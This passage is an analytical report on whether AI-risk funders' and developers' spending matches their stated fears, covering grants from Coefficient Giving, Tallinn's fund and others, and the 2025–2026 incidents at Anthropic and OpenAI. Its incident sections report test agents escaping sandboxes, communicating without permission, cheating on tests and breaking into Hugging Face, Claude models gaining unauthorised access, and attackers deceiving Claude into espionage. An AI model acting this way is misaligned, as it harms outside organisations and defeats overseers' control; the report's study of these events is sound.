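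Some studies have compared other answers from the same people. The summit's organisers found the split at 2032 by comparing respondents' timelines with their attitudes to misalignment work. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues compared each person's estimate of catastrophic risk with the level that person would accept. The estimate equalled or exceeded the acceptable level for 61% of those who answered both questions.

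Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could check whether experts who rated misalignment as more severe than weapons and cyberattacks were also more likely to name it as a top concern. That would not show whether these beliefs affect how experts would allocate funding. The summit's organisers could have come closer to showing this by asking attendees to divide their overall risk estimate among the routes before asking where resources should go. They would also have needed to say whether total resources were fixed.

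## What funders say they fear and what they pay for, 2023–2026

The surveys mostly collected opinions about how other people should spend their money. Foundations and governments have their own budgets, and several have published what they fear, so outsiders can compare their stated fears with their spending, at least for whole organisations.

### Coefficient Giving's three routes

The largest private funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. In 2025, *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, by two of its leaders, Berger and Oehlsen, described three "risk pathways" that particularly worried them. The first is that people might misuse AI to design bioweapons or to keep an authoritarian regime in power. The second is that humanity might lose control of advanced AI agents after handing over critical decisions too quickly. The third is that military and information systems might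 change so fast that a crisis escalates before anyone can react. These are close to misuse, accident and structural risk. In 2016 the foundation had ranked most indirect harms below misuse and accidents, so presenting structural risk as equal to them was a change.

Berger and Oehlsen sorted the foundation's work by function and did not say which route to catastrophe they thought most likely. Some grants pay for visibility, such as tests of whether models scheme against their developers or can help with virology and hacking. Others pay for safeguards against misalignment, misuse or both, such as interpretability and computer security. The rest pay for capacity, mostly fellowships, courses and career advice, which bring people into the field without determining what they will work on.

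The foundation has also supported both sides of a dispute about misuse. In 2024 *Politico* discussed papers from two groups that Coefficient Giving had funded. One paper found that language models could help people with little laboratory training to develop new pathogens. The other, from the think tank RAND, found that current models did not substantially raise the risk of a biological attack. Funding both sides is sensible for a funder who wants to find out how serious a route is, so the grants are poor evidence of how serious the funder already thinks it is.

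### Why the budget grew

According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the foundation committed $168M to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351M in 2025, and expected to commit over $1B in 2026. It committed $352M in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30M in 2024 to $65M in 2025, and passed $150M before the end of 2026.

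Biosecurity's share of the foundation's combined AI and biosecurity funding hardly changed, going from 15% in 2024 to 16% in 2025. If the foundation commits exactly $1B to AI and $150M to biosecurity in 2026, the share will be 13%. A funder that had become much more or much less worried about misuse would probably have changed this share as its budget grew several times over.

The shares are only a rough guide to beliefs about the route to catastrophe. Some of the AI money funds work on misuse, and some of the biosecurity money has little to do with AI. The biosecurity team's plan covers protective equipment, buildings that limit the spread of infection, detectors that work for any pathogen, and vaccines and drugs that can be ready quickly. These would help against a natural pandemic, a terrorist's virus or a virus designed by a misaligned AI.

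Coefficient Giving attributes the growth in its AI work to shorter timelines and to the many new donors who may soon arrive. Neither reason concerns the route to catastrophe. The head of its work on AI and biosecurity expects transformative AI sooner than before because of faster technical progress, AI agents that write software, the revenue of AI companies and personal experience of using the systems.

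Coefficient Giving sees the prospect of new donors as a reason to spend more now, even though their money would make the field less neglected. It argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so a group funded now can be large enough in two years to use other donors' money well. On this argument, it matters which route to catastrophe the new donors will prioritise. If most of them work at AI companies and like technical alignment research, a funder trying to fill gaps should build up other kinds of work first. The foundation has not said that it expects new donors to fit this description.

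Technical safety's share of the AI budget did grow. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that technical safety grants rose from $46M in 2024 to $157M in 2025. If these figures use the same categories as the totals above, technical safety went from 27% of the AI portfolio to 45%. Berger, the chief executive, attributed the increase to tractability, saying that more capable models had made useful safety experiments easier to run and that the main shortage had shifted from promising ideas to money and people. In the allocation model used earlier, the funder raised t for this kind of work and left p unchanged.

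According to the letter, the foundation has tried to follow the model's rule that an extra dollar should do about as much good in one cause as in another. Berger now wants it to rely less on this rule. For many of its best grants, there was nothing to fund until staff recruited a founder or practically built the organisation themselves. In the model, tractability is a fact that the funder discovers, but a funder who creates organisations can change it.

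That makes spending hard to predict, even for the funders themselves. In March 2026 Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because creating new groups takes more staff time than renewing old grants. A few months later the foundation was on course to nearly triple its AI giving. It had cut steps from its approval process, and 12 days after first talking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10M for him to set up an institute.

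Beliefs about the route to catastrophe still explain some of the foundation's spending. Its largest AI safety grant is $160M for Resolution, a new organisation in which Geoffrey Irving is to expand rigorous alignment research. Its grant-makers also recommended more than $70M over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrusted models under control, and $68M over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress that isn't specific to any one route. Resolution and Redwood together account for at least $230M of work on misalignment. A funder that dismissed loss of control would be unlikely to make those two grants, however short its timelines. Taking loss of control seriously explains why the foundation funds this work, but it explains much less about why the money arrived in 2026.

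### Funders with narrower aims

Of the funders, Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit founded in 2019, most closely matches its spending to its fears. It wants to prevent catastrophes that arise from conflict or from malevolent and fanatical people using AI, and it also cares about the welfare of AI systems. It gave about $30M in 2025 and now advertises up to $100M a year in grants and investments, including some for animal welfare. It committed $15M to the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on how advanced AI systems can cooperate. To prevent misuse, it favours controls on powerful chips and better information security, which limit who can obtain dangerous systems.

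But a funder that favors neglected work could make the same grants. The funder in the allocation model thought accidents were the more likely route, but gave nothing to preventing them once others spent about $233M on it. Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants alone came to $157M in 2025, and its budget has grown since. So even if Macroscopic privately thought misalignment was the most likely route, it could still leave that work to others.

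In June 2026, some funders with different aims funded the same research. Google DeepMind's *Scaling AI Safety Research for a Multi-Agent World* (2026) announced up to $10M for studies of what happens when millions of AI agents from different organisations interact. The other funders were Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, with support from Google's charitable arm. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the partners argue that work on the safety and alignment of individual models is not enough. Two years earlier, Delaney and colleagues had found no company papers on the subject in their count. Google DeepMind had left structural risks out of its 2025 plan because it considered them too much for one developer to address, which may be why it is now working with partners.

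Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, funds most of the grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund arranges. His published priorities include certifying data centres, speed limits on AI, liability laws, committees with a veto, and off-switches. Most of these remedies would make both accidents and misuse less likely, so someone could share his priorities whether they expect a catastrophe to come from an accident or from misuse.

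Tallinn also delegates much of the choice. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), 12 recommenders estimated how much good extra money to each applicant would do at different levels of funding, and revised their estimates after discussion. Tallinn specified how much he valued deferring to each recommender. Software then simulated many ways of delegating the money among them, and Tallinn could adjust the result.

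The process recommended $34.33M. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that 86% of this went to organisations working on AI, 7% to biosecurity, and the rest to other causes, including longevity and fertility. Five groups that campaign for rules on AI or for a halt to its development (the AI Policy Institute, MIRI, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and the Secure AI Project) received about $4.9M, or 14% of the total. The list reflects Tallinn's priorities, but it also includes forecasting, journalism and a good deal of mathematics.

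The recommenders worked in three panels, which disagreed sharply about some applicants. The Freedom Track recommended $1,561,000 for MIRI, and the Main Track recommended $46,000. For SecureDNA, which screens synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences, the Main Track recommended $1,423,000 and the Freedom Track $77,000. Two of the six people on the Main Track ran MIRI and may have had to recuse themselves from that decision, which could explain part of the gap over MIRI. Even so, the choice of panel could shift more than a million dollars between a group that fears an AI takeover and one that guards against engineered pathogens, without any change in Tallinn's beliefs.

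Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors, so the grants it arranges depend on its clients' interests as well as its own beliefs. A staff member reported that it directed more than $60M in 2025. It also runs a public fund for catastrophic risks from emerging technology such as AI. Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* reports that 2,171 people gave this fund $1.5M in 2025, or about $690 each. These donors defer to Longview's judgement, and most probably never have to decide between accidents and misuse.

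Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, ran a $10M programme of mostly academic AI safety research in 2025. It wants a better scientific understanding of AI safety and does not organise this work around a particular catastrophe. It also spends more widely on making AI useful.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, is the newest of the large funders. It made no AI safety grants in 2025, but plans to give away $1B across all its causes in 2026. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs its programme on "AI resilience", which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. Funding biosecurity and cybersecurity makes sense for a funder that fears people will misuse AI. A charity can also strengthen society's defences in both areas without telling an AI company how to build its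 models.

| Funder | Stated concern | Main grants for AI safety and related work | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Misuse, loss of control, institutions that cannot keep up | Resolution, Redwood Research, Epoch AI; biosecurity | $351M for AI in 2025, over $1B expected in 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Biological and cyber threats, model safety, effects on young people | "AI resilience" programme | Perhaps $250M in 2026, an outside guess |
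| Longview | Catastrophic risks from emerging technology | Grants it recommends to donors | Over $60M in 2025 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Conflict, malevolent or fanatical users, AI welfare | Cooperative AI Foundation | About $30M in 2025, up to $100M a year planned |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Extinction, with restrictions on AI as a main remedy | AI Futures Project, AI Policy Institute, MIRI, SecureDNA | $34M in 2025 |
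| Schmidt Sciences | Gaps in the science of AI safety | Academic research, safety of interacting agents | About $10M in 2025 |

The sizes are not strictly comparable because Macroscopic's planned figure includes investments and animal welfare, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's includes causes other than AI. Tallinn also gives outside the fund's main round. He reported $51M in grants for 2024 in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025).

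### Funders who agree about the route

These funders may disagree more clearly about how hard AI is to control than about accidents and misuse. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace this disagreement to the field's first decades. MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute thought alignment was extremely difficult and expected AI to improve very suddenly. The people around Open Philanthropy after 2015 thought the technical problems were more manageable and expected slower progress, which would leave time to learn from experiments.

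Both groups fear an accident, but they want to fund different work. Someone who thinks language models will soon be able to do much of the safety research has a reason to support that research and to work closely with the companies that build the models. Someone who expects this to fail or backfire has a reason to support a pause until a technical solution is in sight. Tallinn's speed limits fit the more pessimistic view, and Redwood's experiments on today's models fit the more hopeful one, although Coefficient Giving says it has no single theory of how to make AI go well and funds a range of approaches.

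Campos and Schiff also explain why funders do not settle such disagreements by looking at results. An environmental charity can measure a river's water quality before and after a grant. Human extinction could happen only once, so funders cannot compare cases to learn which grants prevent it. They rely instead on indirect signs of progress, and which signs they trust depends on the strategy they already believe in.

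Funders usually judge a grant by what difference it made, which adds more guesswork. If ten other teams are working on the same problem as a grant recipient, the grant may have brought her discovery forward only slightly. People still argue in this way about the $30M that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI in 2017, though no one can check what would have happened without it. Critics say the grant helped to speed up AI. Defenders reply that OpenAI would otherwise have raised the money elsewhere or a little sooner, and that the grant bought some influence over its approach to safety.

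Their chapter is a history and an interpretation, and it does not statistically compare beliefs and grants. Campos is also part of the history he describes, since he founded SaferAI, for which Tallinn's fund recommended $311,000 in 2025. Still, if he and Schiff are right, a study that recorded only whether each funder feared accidents or misuse would put Tallinn and the alignment researchers' other supporters in the same category and miss the belief that divides them.

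### From safety to security

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. That June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new remit emphasised cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and the dangers of foreign AI systems.

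Based on these announcements alone, we would expect money to move from accidents to misuse. The British institute's grants for outside researchers are one way to test that expectation. In October 2024, under its old name, the institute invited proposals on "systemic AI safety". Its guidance for applicants, *Examples of systemic AI safety projects and focus areas* (2024), distinguishes this from research on AI models themselves, using AI-generated misinformation as its example. The guidance points applicants toward studying how AI affects people and society, and toward engineering safe infrastructure.

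In July 2025, the institute launched the Alignment Project with an initial £15M for research on keeping AI systems from acting against their developers' intentions. The fund had grown to £27M by February 2026. So after the institute replaced "safety" with "security" in its name, its most prominent grant programme was about misalignment, the kind of accident the new name seemed to play down. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) also mentions that the institute had taken up research on controlling models that try to subvert their safeguards, a line of work Redwood pioneered.

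One explanation is that the name was meant for a political audience. The government announced it days after Britain and the United States had declined to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris, when the new American administration was suspicious of "AI safety". Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, said that the institute's work would not change. "Security" is also a broad term, and a government can regard a system that escapes human control as a threat to national security without believing that anyone meant harm.

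The institute's staff may matter as much as its name. Irving, who now leads Resolution, was its chief scientist and had helped invent the method of training models through debate that Google DeepMind describes in its safety plan. An institute with such a chief scientist is well placed to run an alignment programme, whatever it is called.

However, other funders helped pay for the Alignment Project, so it is an imperfect measure of what the British government wanted. The first partners included Canada's AI safety institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined later. The project also doesn't show how the institute divides its whole budget of about £66M a year. Much of that budget pays for staff who test models, including for whether they could help with weapons and cyberattacks, and the new team on criminal misuse added to this work. The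 institute seems to have expanded its work on both routes to catastrophe, though it talked mostly about one.

The American change is harder to test because the centre has no grant programme of similar size. In 2024 its predecessor set up a task force to test models for national security risks, such as nuclear, biological and cyber threats. The emphasis on misuse therefore began under the previous president, before the word "safety" was dropped from the name.

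### Too little staff or too little money

Coefficient Giving says that staff time is its main constraint. One of its grant-makers reported that as the technical safety team roughly tripled in size, its giving grew almost in proportion, and each dollar seemed to do about as much good as before. If worthwhile projects had been running out, the later grants should have looked worse. A shortage of people to assess proposals therefore explains the low spending of 2024 better than doubts about misalignment do, although the grant-makers were judging their own grants.

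In 2026 the foundation's staff expected a new AI grant-maker to award at least $30M in their first year. A critic asked how money could go unspent when several established groups could each use another $10M. Staff replied that some groups did not want to depend too much on one funder, while others could use more money but not as well as the best alternative. Some were still waiting for someone to review their request. So the staff shortage the foundation describes is partly a result of its high standard for grants, and a funder with a lower standard could have spent more with the same staff.

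The shortage also affects which projects exist. Coefficient Giving recruits from the same pool as the AI companies, where it says some candidates could earn millions of dollars a year. If few experts in a subject are willing to become grant-makers, grants in that subject will lag even when the foundation's leaders think the subject is important.

Tallinn's fund, by contrast, is short of money. He wrote in 2025 that its money was getting "ridiculously contested", and Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists more grants that the fund's recommenders would have made with a larger budget. Both funders work on AI catastrophe, so an applicant's chances can depend on whether it approached the one that was short of staff or the one that was short of money.

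The size of Tallinn's giving has depended partly on the price of ether, a cryptocurrency. For 2024 he promised 20,000 times ether's lowest price that year. The price never fell below $2,100, so the promise was worth $42M. A lower price would have reduced what he owed even if his fear of AI had not changed. His fund plans to spread its money more widely in 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* sets aside $6M to $12M for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement, about 30% of the $20M to $40M that the fund expects to distribute.

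Reputation and politics also affect grants. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna provide most of Coefficient Giving's money, turns down some projects that Coefficient Giving's staff consider outstanding. Coefficient Giving cites conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy as an example. A group that lobbies Republicans may also do better if its money comes from donors Republicans trust, just as a group working in Brussels benefits from European money.

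Good Ventures has also stopped supporting several organisations associated with the rationalist community, including MIRI. MIRI is among the organisations most worried about an AI accident, so this decision alone is a misleading guide to the donors' beliefs. Tallinn's fund recommended $1.6M for MIRI in 2025 and $1.3M for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the rationalists' main website.

Coefficient Giving uses such gaps to attract other donors. It says it can typically find them opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants in AI safety. The estimate deserves some caution because Coefficient Giving is an adviser seeking clients. But if the estimate is even roughly right, who funds the work can greatly affect which work gets done, regardless of what the donors believe about the route.

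### Donors who own shares in AI companies

Several of these funders have a financial interest in the companies whose products worry them. Tallinn led the 2021 round in which Anthropic raised its first $124M. Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and Macroscopic, then called the Center for Emerging Risk Research, also invested. Tallinn had earlier invested in DeepMind and served as one of its directors, as LCFI's *Jaan Tallinn* notes. He has said that he tried to remain a small investor to avoid speeding the companies up, which is hard to reconcile with leading a round.

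A stake could bias a donor towards work that makes AI products more reliable and away from work that might restrict them. It cannot easily explain the differences between these four donors, because they all invested in the same company but funded different things. Tallinn is the clearest counterexample, since the speed limits and vetoes he supports could reduce the value of his shares. A stake might still explain something that all four neglect, but nobody could detect that by comparing them.

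The OpenAI Foundation has much more at stake. When investors valued OpenAI at $852B in March 2026, the foundation's stake was worth about $220B. If that stake lost half a per cent of its value, the foundation would lose $1.1B, more than it plans to give away in 2026. None of its announced AI programmes would require OpenAI to slow down. A financial motive could explain this, but its leaders may also have chosen these programmes because they think strong defences are the best answer to powerful AI. Grants to groups campaigning for limits on OpenAI would be better evidence of the foundation's independence than any number of grants for biosecurity.

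New donors may create the same difficulty on a larger scale. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and other employees have promised shares. Some people in the field worry that this money will favour technical research, which suits AI companies, over political campaigns against them. But even a strong preference for technical research could come from conviction or colleagues as easily as from money.

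### What the grant lists leave out

Published grants are an incomplete record of spending. Coefficient Giving, for example, does not publish every grant. The two funds that contain most of its AI work list about $400M for 2025, while it reports $351M for technical safety, security and field-building. The $351M probably excludes some work on the lists, such as policy, and includes some unpublished grants. If grants on sensitive subjects, such as computer security or biological weapons, are more likely to go unpublished, the public record will make a funder look less worried about misuse than it is.

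Funders also don't always pay the full sum they announce. More than a quarter of the money that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2025 was in matching pledges, which recipients could collect only if they raised money from others. These pledges made up $1,392,000 of MIRI's $1,607,000. Large grants often cover several years. Redwood's $70M counts as a 2026 commitment but will also fund work in 2027 and 2028. Adding up several funders' budgets can also count money twice when one funder gives to another.

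Tallinn's 2025 grants are fairly easy to sort by cause. One estimate put the total for AI between $28.2M and $30.6M, depending on how organisations that did more than one kind of work are counted. Sorting the AI grants by route to catastrophe would be much harder, because nearly every entry on the list is for "general support", which lets the recipient decide which danger to work on.

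## Developers' responses to real misuse and real accidents, 2025–2026

Incidents can also help test whether beliefs about the route to catastrophe affect priorities, because they give a developer new evidence on a known date. In the year from September 2025, Anthropic caught people using its model for espionage, and both Anthropic and OpenAI found that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers. None of this came close to a catastrophe, but it involved abilities the companies had warned about. If such evidence changes priorities, the espionage should have led to more work on misuse, and the break-ins to more work on accidents.

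### The espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding tool. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the users were almost certainly a group sponsored by the Chinese state. They tried to break into about thirty companies and government agencies and succeeded in a few cases. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack, while Claude did 80–90% of the work. Anthropic said the attackers had tricked Claude by hiding the purpose of the work and posing as a security firm.

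Over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts, warned the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then expanded its detection systems, built better filters and published its report on 13 November. It did not announce a pause in training, a delayed release or a transfer of staff. Its Threat Intelligence team, which already existed to look into misuse, carried out the investigation.

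Anthropic asked why it should keep developing models that people could use this way. It answered that the same abilities help defenders, and that its own investigators had relied on Claude to analyse the evidence. The argument is reasonable, but it would justify continuing development after almost any cyberattack, and it suits a company that sells the model.

Anthropic could have considered misuse important and still responded modestly, because an event it expected gave it less reason to change its plans than a surprise would have. It already had a team and filters to counter misuse, and shortly before the report it had argued that AI had become useful to hackers.

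### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face began with a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI told AI agents to exploit software flaws, and switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Between 8 and 13 July 2026 they got round both restrictions, shared what they found and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

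OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident to four kinds of behaviour. The agents cheated to get better scores, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves. The company admitted that it had not extended its usual monitoring to these tests, and estimated that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

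OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one team saw an agent using the unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. According to the company's technical report, an alert led staff to the board again on 27 June, but on-call responders advised that the test did not have to stop. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. Staff fixed the flaws they knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders handling the outage did not understand the significance of the agents' communication. An outside check on this explanation would be useful, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7–13 July.

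So the first evidence of an accident changed very little, but the response after 20 July was much larger. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then let work resume case by case. It moved staff to security, safety and alignment but did not say how many. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and learn from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. In training, it now rewards models for stopping when a task is broken and teaches them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

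OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Unlike OpenAI's fixed pledge of computing power to its Superalignment team, this amount will grow as the company runs more models that need monitoring, unless monitoring becomes more efficient.

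In September another research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models, then had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws and routes to the internet, which OpenAI fixed before resuming on 1 October. The July break-in was the best-known case of unauthorised activity by OpenAI's agents, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company has told more than 100 organisations about such activity.

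The same month, OpenAI reportedly dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do (Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). This is the clearest sign of accident risk affecting a release, because the problem was the model's own behaviour rather than what a customer might ask of it. But OpenAI could also have had a commercial motive, since few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions.

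### An attack nobody ordered

Developers had planned for cyberattacks mainly as a form of misuse, but the attack on Hugging Face was an accident that happened during a test meant to measure that danger. OpenAI had asked its agents to exploit software inside the test, and they attacked the company without being told to.

The intrusion looked like an ordinary crime to Hugging Face, which reported it to law enforcement before learning who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, and an employee who helped write the company's analysis told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Stolen credentials are just as dangerous without malicious intent, and a company under attack may have no way of knowing whether a person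 is behind it.

OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that behaviour like this does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incidents. Recognising it can take specialists from several teams, which may help explain why the leaders handling the July outage missed what other staff had already seen. The company is now adding a misalignment procedure to its incident response plan. Treating accidents and misuse separately can therefore affect who notices a warning as well as who gets funding.

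OpenAI found that running its models with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to compromise computer systems in the test by a factor of more than 100. Its filters against customers' cyberattacks would also have flagged the agents' work, but OpenAI had a good reason to leave them off, because they would have hidden the abilities it wanted to measure. This overlap in safeguards supports Shah and colleagues' view that some measures protect against both misuse and misalignment.

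### Anthropic's breaches and its earlier security drive

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to examine its own tests. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models, running without their safeguards against hacking, had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside organisation's test environment had been left connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: the models may have explained away signs that their targets were real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had contributed to the first alignment problem by telling the models they had no internet access.

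Anthropic paused hacking tests of unreleased models by outside testers and briefly paused its own. It also paused some of its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. It built a system that blocks attempts to escape from a test and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to check that tasks can be solved and to state clearly what is off limits. In September, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment this severe. It added new tests, including one with no permitted solution.

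Its researchers also investigated whether faulty training could produce this kind of behaviour by training a model on 80 real environments in which it could cheat. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and gave advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several publicly available Claude models misbehaved to the same degree. The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can make a model more dangerous, but not that this caused the July incidents. It is also an example of an accident that could help someone commit misuse.

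Anthropic reassigned roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy as part of a security drive that, according to its own post, began in early April, more than three months before OpenAI's disclosure. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* instead presents the move as part of the response to the breaches. Some researchers also left model training to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. The company had concluded that its Mythos model was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and that its own use of AI agents had outgrown its controls.

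That spring Anthropic also froze changes to its training environments because faulty ones were appearing faster than staff could fix them. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. In February it had discarded three days of training after a model began cheating. The company described all this only after the July incidents, when it had an interest in appearing careful, but it admitted that the security drive had largely failed to cover tests, especially those run by outsiders.

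The largest staff transfer for which either company has given a number was therefore a response to more capable models, not to a public incident of either kind. The espionage may have contributed, but Anthropic doesn't give it as a reason.

### Did the incidents cause the changes?

The main interruptions to the companies' work began at different times and for different stated reasons.

| Measure | Began | Lasted | Stated reason |
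|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic reassigns about 150 product engineers | Early April 2026 | Until early summer for most teams | Exposure to attack growing faster than defences |
| Anthropic freezes changes to training environments | April 2026 | About a month | Cheating, faulty tasks and other training errors |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training environments | After the July disclosures | Several weeks, longer for some | The incidents |
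| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Between late July and mid-August 2026 | Two weeks | Hugging Face and Astra's hacking ability |
| OpenAI delays its largest planned training run | By mid-August 2026 | Until 28 August | Hugging Face and Astra's hacking ability |
| OpenAI pauses training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September 2026 | 11 days | A model's unauthorised internet access |

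*Path to Astra* gives the end date for the largest run, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the length of the September pause.

The timing suggests that the incidents caused the last four measures, but OpenAI gave two reasons for what it did in August, the break-in and the possibility that Astra was at the Critical level for cyberattacks. Under OpenAI's existing rules, the second reason would have required some of that work anyway. The September pause is better evidence that incidents led to these measures, because the company cited only a single new incident as its reason.

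Existing rules may explain more than the Astra decision. A May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already covered loss of control, incident response and reporting to outsiders, and in September OpenAI said that the summer pause had carried out an existing commitment. Yet the rules did not lead staff to stop the test in June. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI is also rewriting its main safety framework, most of which dates from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. The incident seems to have affected how seriously the company applied its rules and what it wanted them to cover.

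OpenAI's two training pauses were costly, but they were short and partial. They lasted 25 days in all, about 7% of a year, and Fortune reports that smaller-scale training and tests continued during the first. OpenAI has not said how much the delays cost or how many people it reassigned. The monitoring requirement may prove better evidence that the company's priorities have changed, because OpenAI has to keep paying for it.

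Legal exposure is harder to rule out as an explanation because it would produce the same pattern as a growing fear of accidents. In the espionage case, the attackers were users who had deceived Anthropic, and the company could say it had caught them. In July, the developers' own tests had broken into other organisations, one of which had already gone to the police. A company worried only about lawsuits would have good reason to respond more strongly to break-ins by its own tests than to misuse by its users.

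The remedies also differ. A developer can prevent an accident during training by stopping the training, but that doesn't stop a spy from using a released model. The closest equivalent after the espionage would have been to withdraw Claude Code or limit it to vetted customers, which would have directly cost Anthropic sales. Anthropic may therefore have responded mildly in 2025 and more strongly in 2026 because of what each remedy cost and could achieve, more than because of which route it feared. Claude had also become more capable in the meantime.

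Customers and staff may also have influenced the response. OpenAI said the July break-in did not affect customer data or its products, which makes customer pressure less likely as the immediate cause. But businesses want agents they can trust, and both companies were preparing to go public. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought even more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause. OpenAI had recently lost its head of safety systems and several other people who had worked on safety or ethics.

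Even a sincere change of mind need not alter how a developer divides its budget. Suppose a developer considers accidents and misuse equally likely to be the main route to catastrophe. It thinks an incident like the one at Hugging Face has a 60% chance of happening in a given year if accidents are the main route, and a 40% chance if misuse is. After such an incident, it should raise its estimate for accidents from 50% to 60%. Under the allocation model used earlier, with equal tractability and no other funders, it would then shift $10M of a $100M budget to work on accidents. If it had thought the incident equally likely in both cases, it would not shift any money.

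OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control, but also warned that other people might use similar abilities deliberately. Its tighter security helps against both accidents and misuse, and only some of the changes, such as training agents to stop when a task is impossible, are aimed mainly at accidents. The incidents probably made safety work in general more urgent, more than they shifted it towards accidents.

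These concerns predated July. In a June copy of its safety roadmap, Anthropic called for quick and dramatic improvements in security, safeguards against misuse and alignment. OpenAI had described a persistent model that, in situations where earlier models would have stopped, often looked for ways to act outside its test environment.

#### After training resumed

OpenAI's new safeguards rely partly on staff and software being able to read a model's written reasoning. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* describes a September article claiming that Astra's design improved performance but made its reasoning less visible. Keeping reasoning readable could test OpenAI's priorities more than a short pause, because giving up a more capable design would mean accepting a lasting commercial cost for the sake of safety.

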